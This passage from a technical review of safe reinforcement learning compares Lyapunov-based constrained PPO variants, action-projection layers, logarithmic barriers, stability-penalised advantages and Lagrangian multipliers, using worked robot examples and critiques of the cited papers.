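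Here $[x]_+$ means $\max(0, x)$. The result is the permitted step closest to $u$, with distance measured by $H$, which is why the method is called parameter projection. The multiplier $\lambda$ weights the constraint cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian, but SPPO computes it from scratch each round instead of adjusting the previous round's value.

Substituting the formula for $e$ and dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns the averaged condition into

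$$\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0) + \frac{\bar{c}^\top\Delta}{1-\gamma} \leq d_0$$

The left-hand side is a first-order estimate of the new policy's total cost. The same constraint appears in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), whose method, CPO, uses no Lyapunov function. CPO puts a hard limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence, whereas SPPO uses a penalty. CPO also finishes with a line search, which shortens the step until estimates from the recorded data satisfy both the budget and the KL limit. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the later version of the 2019 preprint, describes CPO without its line search as a special case of its weight-correcting method. Its experiments use SPPO as a stand-in for CPO, so they can't show that SPPO improves on CPO.

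So averaging undoes the conversion of a total budget into a condition at every state. This helps in the two-corridor example, where the policy can use budget saved in corridor A to move faster in corridor B, so a single update from the slow baseline reaches the best policy within budget.

It works there because the robot's speed has no effect on which corridor comes next. Suppose instead that each run has two decisions and a budget of 1, without discounting. The robot first turns left, at no cost, or right, into a room where it can be careful at no cost or reckless at a cost of 10. The baseline turns right in 10% of runs and is always careful. The average therefore weights recklessness in the room by 0.1, and the estimated cost of always being reckless there is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, exactly the budget. If the same update also raises the chance of turning right to 20%, the true cost is 2. Applying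 the condition at every state would have prevented this. With $e = 0.5$, the robot could be reckless at most 5% of the time in the room, so the cost would stay within 0.5 even if it always turned right.

CPO's line search wouldn't catch this error either, because it checks the new policy on states that the old one visited. What limits the error is the limit on how far the policy may move. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one exact CPO update

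$$\mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) \leq d_0 + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon_D$ is about 1,400. If $\varepsilon_D$ is 0.1, the bound permits an overrun of 140, while a HalfCheetah that speeds at every single step runs up only 100. The bound is therefore nearly useless at ordinary discount factors. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent method with a bound of the same kind, has the same weakness unless $\delta$ shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Neither bound covers errors in the estimated costs.

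Those errors matter in practice. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) reports that CPO tends to swing above and below the budget because its cost estimates are noisy and because the constraint doesn't affect the update until the policy is already close to the limit. SPPO has the second problem too, since $\lambda$ is zero whenever the unconstrained step appears to satisfy the constraint. SPPO is also sensitive to errors in the learned cost at the starting state, which determines $e$. If the network underestimates the baseline's total cost by 5, the update allows 5 more in cost than it should, and the policy may exceed the budget by that much even if every other estimate is perfect.

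### Correcting the action

The second method checks each action just before the robot takes it, without changing the policy's weights. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea it adapts, a last layer in the policy network that changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep some physical quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, below a limit at the next step. The layer relies on a model of how actions affect that quantity, trained beforehand on random actions, and it suits systems where a bad action takes effect quickly. Chow and colleagues replaced the quantity at the next step with $Q_D$, so the layer accounts for costs that arise much later.

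Let $a_\theta$ be the action the network proposes in state $s$, $a_B$ the baseline's action there, and $q = \nabla_a Q_D(s,a)$ the cost gradient at $a_B$, meaning how fast expected cost rises as the action moves away from the baseline's. The layer solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^\top(a - a_B) \leq e$$

If the proposal satisfies the constraint, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the boundary, and the shortest way there is straight against the gradient, so $a = a_\theta - \lambda q$ for some positive $\lambda$. Putting this into $q^\top(a - a_B) = e$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

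$$a = a_\theta - \lambda q, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\left[q^\top(a_\theta - a_B) - e\right]_+}{q^\top q}$$

For example, suppose a single joint has cost gradient 2, baseline action 0, proposed action 0.5 and an allowance of $e = 0.2$. The proposed action would add $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the expected cost, five times the allowance. The correction uses $\lambda = (1 - 0.2)/4 = 0.2$, which gives an action of $0.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.1$ and adds $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ to the expected cost.

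The 2019 preprint gives this formula with a plus sign, $a_\theta + \lambda q$. In the example, that would turn 0.5 into 0.9 and add 1.8 to the expected cost, which is worse than no correction. The plus sign is a mistake. The original proof by Dalal and colleagues and the 2020 version both have a minus sign, so an implementation based on the preprint needs one too.

The 2020 version adds a mixing weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The layer first replaces the proposal with the blend $(1-\eta)a_\theta + \eta a_B$, then applies the same correction. With $\eta = 0.5$, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.25, which the layer still corrects to 0.1. A proposal of 0.15, which the layer would trim to 0.1 without blending, becomes 0.075 and needs no correction. Blending keeps actions near the baseline's, where the linear estimate of cost is most accurate, but sacrifices some reward.

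Action projection keeps more of the original proof than parameter projection does, because it applies a condition at every state the robot actually reaches. But that condition is only a linear approximation to the real one, and it can fail badly when the baseline already takes the lowest-cost action. The cost gradient there is usually zero, so the linear check accepts any proposed action. With $Q_D = a^2$ and a baseline action of 0, for example, a proposal of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the cost, more than the allowance of 0.2, but the linear estimate of the increase is zero. A starting policy trained only to minimise cost will tend to have this problem. The formula also divides by $q^\top q$, so a program has to guard against dividing by zero. The learned $Q_D$ is least reliable in states the baseline seldom visited, where checking the new policy matters most.

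PPO's policies sample actions from a probability distribution. In the 2020 experiments, this is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and the network outputs its mean. Chow and colleagues left policies that also learn the spread to future work. The Lyapunov condition limits the average cost of the policy's actions in a state, so correcting the mean is enough to satisfy it while the linear approximation holds, although individual actions can still exceed the allowance.

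The correction also affects learning. In the example, the layer turns every proposal above 0.1 into 0.1, so proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 earn the same reward, and a small change to either makes no difference. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and they compare two ways of training with such a layer. The first treats the layer as part of the environment, so the network that estimates future reward has to learn the layer's effect. The second passes gradients through the layer into the policy. Aliasing did more damage in the second case, because the part of the gradient that points across the boundary disappears, and blending with the baseline doesn't restore it.

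This weakens one of Chow and colleagues' arguments for action projection, that gradients can flow through the whole policy, including the correction, whereas CPO's line search blocks them. A fairly simple remedy is to penalise unsafe proposals. With that penalty, Markgraf and colleagues found that passing gradients through the layer matched or beat the improved version of the alternative in a range of environments. Their theory doesn't cover PPO, whose clipping and penalties would need a separate analysis. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) instead uses a multiplier on Lyapunov violations during training and a closed-form correction once the policy is in use.

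Another difficulty is that the safe policy is the network and the layer together. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) points out that such layers in general don't certify the network's own weights, so removing the layer removes the protection. The next round needs the corrected policy as its baseline, but that policy contains a layer that refers to the previous baseline, and so on back to the start. Training a new network to imitate the corrected actions, known as distillation, avoids this dependence on earlier baselines, and the 2018 algorithms already did this. However, the imitation is never exact, and its errors can violate the condition that the layer enforced.

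The text of the 2020 version presents the two methods as alternatives, but its pseudocode for SPPO also ends with the action correction, which makes the methods harder to compare.

### A barrier in the objective

SPPO and the action layer do nothing until a step appears to break the condition. LBPO makes cost more expensive well before that. Write $x(s)$ for the extra expected cost of the new policy at state $s$, the quantity that must not exceed $e$. LBPO adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward objective, in effect

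$$w\,\log\big(e - x(s)\big)$$

averaged over sampled states. (The strength $w$ is $\beta$ in the original, the letter PPO uses for its KL penalty.) The logarithm falls to minus infinity as $x(s)$ approaches $e$, so no finite reward could justify reaching the limit. LBPO isn't strictly a version of PPO. Like CPO, it uses a trust region, a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update, which is the older technique that PPO's clipping simplifies.

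The robot with two speeds shows the barrier's effect when the barrier can be computed exactly. Going fast with probability $p$ adds $p$ to the reward per step and $0.4p$ to the cost, and $e$ is 0.2, so the update maximises $p + w\log(0.2 - 0.4p)$. The maximum is at $p = 0.5 - w$ if $w$ is below 0.5. Further updates don't change $p$, because any cost added by one update is subtracted from the next update's allowance.

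| Barrier strength $w$ | Chance of going fast | Return | Constraint cost (budget 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 15.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 14.95 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 14.00 | 2.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.00 | 1.80 |

The barrier permanently leaves part of the budget unused, and the loss of return grows with $w$. Milosevic and colleagues object more generally that penalty and barrier methods solve a slightly different problem from the original one. Their method, C-TRPO, instead builds the barrier into the measure of distance between policies. Steps towards the budget limit then count as longer than steps alongside it, but the best policy within budget stays the same.

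In practice LBPO linearises its objective, including the logarithmic barrier, at the baseline policy, where $x(s) = 0$ and the slope of the barrier is $-w/e$. The update direction is therefore $H^{-1}\big(g - \tfrac{w}{e}\bar{c}\big)$, the same as a multiplier of $w/e$ would give. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 0.005$, a typical setting in LBPO, the multiplier is 0.05 when 10 units of the budget remain, 0.5 when 1 unit remains and 5 when 0.1 units remain. It rises steadily as the budget runs out, whereas SPPO's multiplier stays at zero until the next step appears to exceed the budget.

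But the slope alone doesn't reproduce the barrier's infinite penalty at the limit, and when $e$ is the same at every state, the slope depends on the states only through their average. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds a logarithmic barrier on the total cost, $\tfrac{1}{t}\log(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0))$, to PPO's clipped objective. The barrier's derivative at the baseline is $-\tfrac{1}{t}\,\bar{c}/\big((1-\gamma)(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(s_0))\big)$, which is LBPO's term with $w = 1/t$. To first order, then, LBPO relates to IPO much as SPPO relates to CPO, and the separate conditions at each state are lost again. LBPO follows each step with a line search. If that search evaluates the full barrier, it can enforce the limit at the sampled states, because the logarithm is undefined where $x(s)$ exceeds $e$.

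The unused margin helps when cost estimates are poor. Suppose estimation errors shift the policy's true cost by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4. A policy whose target cost equals the budget will exceed it in half of all rounds. If the target is 0.4 below the budget, as it is for the two-speed robot with $w = 0.1$, the policy will exceed the budget in about 16% of rounds. Four times as many samples would halve the error and reduce that 16% to about 2%, but a policy with no margin would still exceed the budget in half of all rounds.

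Sikchi and colleagues tested LBPO with few samples on a two-dimensional task, over five random seeds, and found that the barrier made its updates more robust to the shortage of data. This agrees with the calculation, but we can't infer from such a small task how large the benefit would be on a robot with dozens of state variables. They also varied the strength of the barrier and found that stronger barriers produced more cautious agents, though they show this trend only in a plot and give no numbers in the text. The result supports their claim that the user can set how conservative the agent is, but a user with a particular budget would still have to find the right strength by trial.

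The barrier causes numerical problems near the limit because $w/e$ grows without bound as $e$ approaches zero. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fix this for a barrier on total cost by continuing the curve as a straight line once the remaining budget falls below $1/\tau^2$ (0.0025 for $\tau = 20$), so the implied multiplier never exceeds $\tau$. The line also continues past the limit, so the penalty remains defined when the policy is over budget, whereas LBPO's logarithm is undefined there.

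### Recovering from a violation

Approximation errors can push the policy over budget even if it started within it. That makes $e$ negative, and there may be no small weight change that satisfies SPPO's constraint. Kushwaha and Biron list empty sets of permitted policies among the typical failures of projection methods, along with biased gradients and policies that become too cautious to explore.

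The usual response is to forget about reward until the cost comes down. CPO's version is

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\bar{c}^\top H^{-1}\bar{c}}}\;H^{-1}\bar{c}$$

which goes as far as the KL limit allows in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest. CPO uses this step only if no change within the KL limit would satisfy the linearised constraint. A policy that is slightly over budget can often get back under it while still pursuing some reward. SPPO takes a plain gradient step on the constraint cost, with its own learning rate. Chow and colleagues note that a rate much higher than the normal one brings the policy back quickly but can make it overly conservative. LBPO also minimises cost alone after a violation. C-TRPO needs a recovery step as well, even though its exact version would never leave the safe set, because it too has to estimate costs from samples.

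Recovery limits how long a violation lasts but doesn't prevent it. The robot has already run the offending policy to collect the data that revealed the violation, and the recovery step relies on the same learned cost function that may have caused it. To make violations rarer, Chow and colleagues suggest reducing the budget $d_0$ by a safety factor. Achiam and colleagues instead add to the cost the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In their experiments this almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but it requires a second learned model, and someone has to decide which states count as unsafe.

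In the abstract of their 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues described interacting with the environment only through "safe policies". In the 2020 version, they changed this to "near-safe policies" and stated that the algorithms have no provable safety guarantee because they don't account for errors in the learned functions. They treated the recovery rule as an optional setting in the 2020 experiments, searched over it together with the learning rate and batch size, and reported the best combination for each algorithm. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the Lyapunov condition from that of the recovery rule. Sikchi and colleagues later examined this question using a control that had only the recovery rule.

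## Adding a stability penalty to PPO's advantage

POLYC and LPPO both train a stability Lyapunov function $L$ alongside the policy and reduce the advantage of any action after which $L$ rises. They leave the rest of PPO unchanged, including the reward, the value network and the clip. Neither method has a budget to exceed, so neither needs a safe baseline policy or a recovery step.

Neither algorithm limits harm on the way to the goal, so enforcing a cost budget requires adding a separate constraint cost.

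### Training the Lyapunov function

Chang and Gao train the network for $L$ by minimising a loss called the Lyapunov risk, where $s_G$ is the goal state:

$$R(L) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\max(0, -L(s)) + \max\left(0, \dot L\right)\right] + L(s_G)^2, \qquad \dot L = \frac{L(s') - L(s)}{\Delta t}$$

The first term is positive where $L$ is negative, the middle term is the Lyapunov violation, and the last term is positive if $L$ isn't zero at the goal. An earlier version of the loss used the exact rate of change of $L$, which requires the equations of motion, instead of the finite difference $\dot L$.

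The network starts with random weights, and what it learns needn't match the reward. In Chang and Gao's walking-robot tasks, for example, the reward was for moving forward quickly, while $L$ concerned only whether the joints held an upright posture.

The loss is flawed because $L = 0$ everywhere minimises it, and gradient descent can drift towards this solution. Multiplying $L$ by a number $c$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the first two terms by $c$ and the last by $c^2$, so if there are any violations, shrinking $L$ lowers the loss without correcting them. Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability*, report what looks like this failure in TNLF, another algorithm with a self-learned function. Its $L$ quickly approached zero and gave the policy little guidance.

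Gill and Constantiescu add a required rate of decrease, $\mu > 0$, so the middle term in LPPO becomes $\max(0, \dot L + \mu)$. A function that is zero everywhere now has a loss of $\mu$. The new term also sets a scale for $L$, because if $L$ falls at $\mu$ or faster until the system reaches the goal, $L(s)$ must be at least $\mu$ times the time remaining. With $\mu = 0.1$, a state five seconds from the goal needs a value of at least 0.5.

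*MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) excludes the zero function differently, by training $L$ to stay between one and two times the squared distance to the goal. It also trains $L$ to fall by 15% at every step. A system that meets these conditions never gets farther from the goal than $\sqrt{2}$ times its starting distance. This rules out manoeuvres that begin by moving well away from the goal, which LPPO's condition allows.

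LPPO's function also takes the action as an input, and its rate of change is

$$\dot L = \frac{L(s', \pi(s')) - L(s, a)}{\Delta t}$$

In POLYC, a recorded step shows how $L$ changes under the policy that chose the action, so the data go out of date as the policy changes. LPPO's estimate takes the recorded action as given and uses the current policy only to choose the next action, so it can use steps recorded under an older policy. This matters for LSAC, the version that Gill and Constantiescu built on soft actor-critic (an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience). But LPPO empties its store every round, as PPO does, so reusing old data can't be the reason if it learns faster than POLYC.

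Gill and Constantiescu average $L(s,a)$ over the policy's actions to recover a function of the state alone. This leaves a small gap, because the loss pushes $L$ to zero at the goal only for the single action $\pi(s_G)$, while PPO's policy picks actions at random, so the average there can be above zero. The gap disappears if the trained robot always takes the action $\pi(s)$, for instance the mean of the policy's distribution.

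### The augmented advantage

While $L$ is fixed, a change of policy affects only how fast $L$ rises or falls, so both algorithms put the rate of change into the policy update:

$$\text{POLYC:}\quad \hat{A}_\beta = (1-\beta)\,\hat{A} + \beta\,\min(0, -\dot L)$$

$$\text{LPPO:}\quad \hat{A}_\beta = \hat{A} + \beta\,\min\big(0, -(\dot L + \mu)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the Lyapunov term, not PPO's KL penalty. In POLYC it lies between 0 and 1.

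Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.5, and $L$ then rises at a rate of 0.3. With $\mu = 0.1$, the action misses the required rate by 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, LPPO subtracts half of that, 0.2, which leaves an advantage of 0.3. The table gives the resulting advantage for other rates of change, with the same $\hat{A}$, $\mu$ and $\beta$.

| Rate of change of $L$ | LPPO advantage | POLYC advantage |
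|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (falls fast enough) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.05 (falls too slowly for LPPO) | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

With a weight of $\beta = 0.5$, POLYC halves the original advantage even when $L$ is falling, but it does so for every action, so the actions' relative merits don't change. Dividing POLYC's formula by $1-\beta$ gives LPPO's formula with $\mu = 0$ and a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so a weight of 0.5 in POLYC corresponds to a weight of 1 in LPPO.

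The augmented advantage then replaces $\hat{A}$ throughout PPO's clipped objective:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_\beta,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_\beta\right)\right]$$

When $L$ rises at a rate of 0.3, LPPO still makes the action more probable, but less strongly. The objective has a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.5 and levels off at $1.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$ instead of 0.6. When $L$ rises at 1.5, the penalty outweighs the advantage and LPPO makes the action less probable. The two are equal at a rate of 0.9. If $L$ rises more slowly than that, the advantage outweighs the penalty, so the agent learns to take the action even though it breaks the Lyapunov condition. LPPO therefore enforces the condition much less strictly than SPPO, which overrides the reward whenever a step appears to break it.

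The clip also limits how much the penalty can change the policy in one round. The incentive to avoid an action disappears once its probability has fallen by 20%, however steeply $L$ rises after that action.

The minimum with zero leaves an action's advantage unchanged if $L$ already falls fast enough. Without the minimum, the agent would earn a bonus for approaching the goal faster than required, even in a task that rewards something else. MSACL does give this bonus, because its "stability advantage" is positive whenever $L$ has fallen further than required. This is reasonable for the tasks Zhang and colleagues chose, which also reward getting close to a target.

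The policy update depends on how the actions in a state compare, so actions that aren't penalised can still become more probable. If half the actions raise $L$, penalising them shifts probability to the other half. If all of them raise $L$ equally, the penalty cancels out on average (before clipping), because the probabilities have to sum to 1. This is roughly what happens when a pendulum is already balanced upright. $L$ can't fall any further, so LPPO subtracts about $\beta\mu$ from every action's advantage, which does little except add noise.

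The penalty covers a single step, whereas PPO's advantage adds up prediction errors over many. If an action lowers $L$ now but makes a rise unavoidable five steps later, the penalty falls on the later action instead of the one that caused the rise. Zhang and colleagues criticise POLYC for this. MSACL instead compares $L$ with its required level at several later steps and takes a weighted average. One-step checks would be enough if $L$ were a true Lyapunov function for a good policy, because that policy would always have an action that lowers $L$. But early in training, the learned $L$ is usually far from a true Lyapunov function.

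### Using the value function instead

PPO already trains a network to predict return, and in some tasks that network could serve as the Lyapunov function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated chemical reactor, where the agent controls the cooling water's temperature. The reward is minus the squared temperature error, so the value function $V$ should never be positive, and $L = -V$ should be smallest when the reactor is at its target. The method addresses only stability, which the paper distinguishes from keeping the reactor within safety limits.

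They add two penalties to the loss that trains the value network, with weights $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{der}}$:

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}\max(0, V) + \lambda_{\text{der}}\max(0, V_{\text{prev}} - V)$$

The first term penalises positive values of $V$, and the second penalises a fall in $V$, which is a rise in $L$. This form matches their description and their formulas for the other three algorithms they tested. Their printed PPO formula has both signs reversed, which would push $V$ above zero and penalise it for rising, so an implementation should follow the description.

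A more serious problem is that these penalties act on the value estimates and affect the policy only indirectly. A network that outputs $-1$ for every state satisfies both penalties, whatever the reactor does. The paper doesn't define the "previous" value separately for PPO. In its formulas for the other algorithms, this value is the network's estimate for the same data one gradient step earlier, so the difference measures how training changed the network rather than how the reactor's state moved. Torraca Neto and colleagues report less temperature overshoot with the penalties, but steadier value estimates could explain this without any Lyapunov property.

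Even an exact value function may not decrease along the path. Let $c = -r$ be the cost of a step. In a system without randomness, $L(s) = c(s) + \gamma L(s')$, which rearranges to

$$L(s') - L(s) = \frac{(1-\gamma)L(s) - c(s)}{\gamma}$$

So $L$ falls only if the current cost is higher than $(1-\gamma)L(s)$, a weighted average of the current and future costs. A pendulum that needs several swings to get upright can break this condition at the top of an early swing. It is closer to upright there than it will be a moment later, so its current cost may be below the average, even under the best possible policy.

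*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses an example where the optimal policy can be unstable. The state $x$ becomes $2x + u$ at each step, where $u$ is the control, and the cost is $x^2 + u^2$. The controller with the lowest discounted cost stabilises this system only if $\gamma > 1/3$. At $\gamma = 0.2$ it sets $u \approx -0.62x$, so $x$ grows by 38% per step. Later costs are discounted so heavily that stronger control would increase the total discounted cost. The usual $\gamma = 0.99$ is well above this threshold, but the threshold differs between systems.

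They add a learned correction to the value function and require only that a weighted average over several future steps be lower than the current value. In this example, the correction with the ordinary one-step test proves stability for $\gamma$ above 0.81, and averaging over two steps lowers that threshold to 0.62. POLYC and LPPO avoid the discounting problem by learning $L$ separately, which also lets the designer choose any reward.

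### What a low training loss certifies

If the Lyapunov risk is zero, $L$ met the conditions in the loss at the sampled states, under the policy that generated the data. It may violate them at other states or after the next policy update. The risk is also zero if $L = 0$ everywhere, so evaluation needs a separate check that $L$ is clearly positive away from the goal.

LPPO's loss is harder to interpret because it can't reach zero. $L$ can't fall any further at the goal, so each step spent there contributes $\mu$. If a pendulum gets upright after 40 steps of a 200-step run and stays there, the average loss is at least $0.8\mu$. A policy that gets there in 20 steps has a higher minimum, $0.9\mu$, even though it is better. Gill and Constantiescu recognise that the loss can't reach zero and propose training with $\mu$ but certifying stability using the loss without it. They later say that stability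 is certified when the loss that includes $\mu$ converges to zero, which contradicts this and is presumably a slip.

Wang and colleagues object more broadly that one-step conditions like POLYC's don't give a guarantee that can be checked from samples. Their own condition concerns the average change in $L$ over the states a policy visits in the long run. But once a system has settled into its long-run behaviour, the average of $L$ no longer changes, so their condition can hold only if the long-run cost is already zero, which is what they want to prove.

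### Almost Lyapunov functions

Because Chang and Gao don't expect to certify a true Lyapunov function from samples, they rely on a weaker result. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) proved it in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* for functions that fail to decrease in some small regions.

The theorem concerns the band of states where $L$ lies between two levels, $c_1 < c_2$. Across most of the band, $L$ must fall at a rate greater than $aL$, for some constant $a > 0$. In the remaining patches, $L$ may fall more slowly or rise at a rate below $ac_1$. Each connected patch must be smaller than a certain volume, and the system must never stand still in the band. Under these conditions, if $L$ starts slightly below $c_2$, it never rises above $c_2$ and eventually settles near or below $c_1$.

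The proof relies on the rate of change of $L$ varying gradually from state to state. If $L$ is rising at some point on the path, nearby states must belong to the same bad patch, so the patch contains a thin tube around the path. A small patch has room only for a short tube, so a system that keeps moving soon leaves the patch. $L$ therefore rises less inside the patch than it falls on the way in and out.

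Chang and Gao's version of the theorem omits the condition that the system never stands still, and this omission matters for robots. Suppose a controller holds a pendulum 10 degrees from upright, with the motor exactly balancing gravity. $L$ is constant there, so a plot of the violations might show only one tiny patch, even though the pendulum will never get upright.

The theorem limits the size of each patch of violations but not the number of patches, although Gill and Constantiescu describe it as allowing a small number of bounded violations near the goal. It also doesn't cover the immediate surroundings of the goal, so it can show that a robot stays near the goal but not that it reaches it.

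The permitted patches can be very small. Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to a two-dimensional system that spirals towards the origin, using a band between 0.7 and 1 from the origin and a bad patch of radius 0.01. Here a patch can cover at most about 0.02% of the band. The theorem then guarantees that the system gets within about 0.704 of the origin, although it actually converges to the origin. Liu and colleagues call their limit on patch size rather conservative.

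To look for regions of violation, Chang and Gao propose checking $\dot L$ on a grid of states, with a spacing based on how sharply the rate can vary between neighbouring states. An agent without a model of the system can only estimate how sharply it varies. The grid also becomes too large to check as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points, while Chang and Gao's quadrotor, with twelve, would need $10^{24}$. A plot of violations is therefore good evidence for a pendulum, but for a quadrotor it can show only a small part of the possible states.

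When the equations of motion are known, programs can check the Lyapunov conditions over a whole region, and Long and colleagues cite several methods that do this. POLYC and LPPO are designed for agents that don't have these equations. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that their work lacks theoretical support and leave stability guarantees to future research. They also haven't analysed the bias that comes from learning $L$ on data from earlier policies. Even a complete proof for the final policy would not cover training, when the robot is running policies that may have no valid Lyapunov function.

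## How the weight on the constraint sets the trade-off

LPPO lets an agent break the Lyapunov condition whenever an action's advantage is larger than $\beta$ times the amount by which $L$ misses its required decrease. The weight $\beta$ therefore sets how much reward justifies one unit of violation, and someone has to choose it before training. The usual alternative is to learn the weight, raising it while the agent violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. PPO-Lagrangian does this for a cost budget.

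### What the multiplier measures

The Lagrangian of a CMDP subtracts from the return a price $\lambda \geq 0$ on every unit of cost above the budget:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(\mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) - d_0\big)$$

The constrained problem is the same as $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$. If a policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian without limit, so the outer maximum excludes that policy. If a policy is within budget, the Lagrangian is lowest at $\lambda = 0$ (or at any $\lambda$, if the policy uses the budget exactly), where it equals the return.

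PPO-Lagrangian alternates between the two variables. In each round it runs the current policy, estimates its total cost $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, and makes an ordinary PPO update with the advantage replaced by

$$\hat{A} - \lambda \hat{A}_D$$

where $\hat{A}_D$ is the advantage computed from constraint costs instead of rewards. It also updates the multiplier, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{\mathcal{D}} - d_0)\big)$$

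With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this scheme for costs derived from temporal logic rules.

At the solution, $\lambda$ equals the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow. For example, if the robot with two speeds goes fast with probability $p$, its return is $10 + 10p$ and its constraint cost is $1 + 4p$, so each extra unit of cost brings 2.5 units of return. Raising the budget from 3 to 4 therefore raises the best return from 15 to 17.5. Once the budget reaches 5, the robot can always go fast, so a larger budget doesn't raise the return and $\lambda$ is zero.

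Tighter budgets tend to have higher weights, because the agent first gives up the uses of cost that bring the least return. In the two-corridor example where speed brings more return in B, a unit of cost brings 7.5 units of return in B and 2.5 in A. The weight is 7.5 until the budget is large enough for the robot to always go fast in B, at a total cost of about 2.9, and 2.5 after that. Any weight between those two values makes the robot go fast in B and slowly in A, for a return of 24.2 out of a possible 24.5. The Lyapunov update with a constant allowance stopped improving at 19.7. A single weight can therefore divide a budget between states better than a separate condition at each state, because the agent compares the return from speed in each corridor.

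The multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the multiplier in the two-speed example becomes 25, and a learning rate that suited the old rewards will be too low for the new ones. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) proposes a way to make training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. Some PPO implementations rescale both advantages before combining them, so $\lambda$ is no longer return per unit of cost.

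### Why a learned price oscillates

For the robot with two speeds and a budget of 3, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = 10 + 2\lambda + p\,(10 - 4\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 2.5, the best policy always goes fast, at a cost of 5; if $\lambda$ is above 2.5, it always goes slow, at a cost of 1. At exactly 2.5, every $p$ gives the same value, so maximising that value doesn't single out the policy we want, which goes fast half the time. An algorithm that fully retrained the policy after each small change in $\lambda$ would end up alternating between costs of 5 and 1. Its average cost would be 3, exactly the budget, but half its policies would be over budget by 2.

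PPO changes the policy gradually, so the policy cycles smoothly instead of jumping. Suppose that in each round $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 times the amount over budget, and $p$ then moves by $0.01 \times (10 - 4\lambda)$, a small step up the slope of the Lagrangian. The robot starts at $p = 0.75$, where the cost is 4, with $\lambda$ at its correct value of 2.5. The cost is over budget, so $\lambda$ rises and the robot slows down. By the time the cost has fallen to the budget of 3, $\lambda$ has risen to about 3.3, so the robot keeps slowing until its cost is about 2. While the cost is under budget, $\lambda$ falls and the robot eventually speeds up again. After about 50 rounds the cost is back at 4. The cycle never dies out, even though the cost estimates are perfect.

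Stooke and colleagues explain this with control theory. The multiplier adds up how far the cost has exceeded the budget, so it works like an integral controller, which responds to accumulated rather than current error. It peaks only when the cost has returned to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. In their analysis, any damping comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. Both are linear in the two-speed example, so it has no damping. Real tasks usually have some curvature, but Stooke and colleagues still saw the cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training on a simulated four-legged robot.

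Changing $\lambda$ more slowly than the policy, as convergence proofs for these methods assume, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may then exceed the budget for many rounds before the penalty takes effect. Satija and colleagues add that training has to run on three time scales, with value estimates changing fastest, then the policy, then $\lambda$, and that this is hard to tune.

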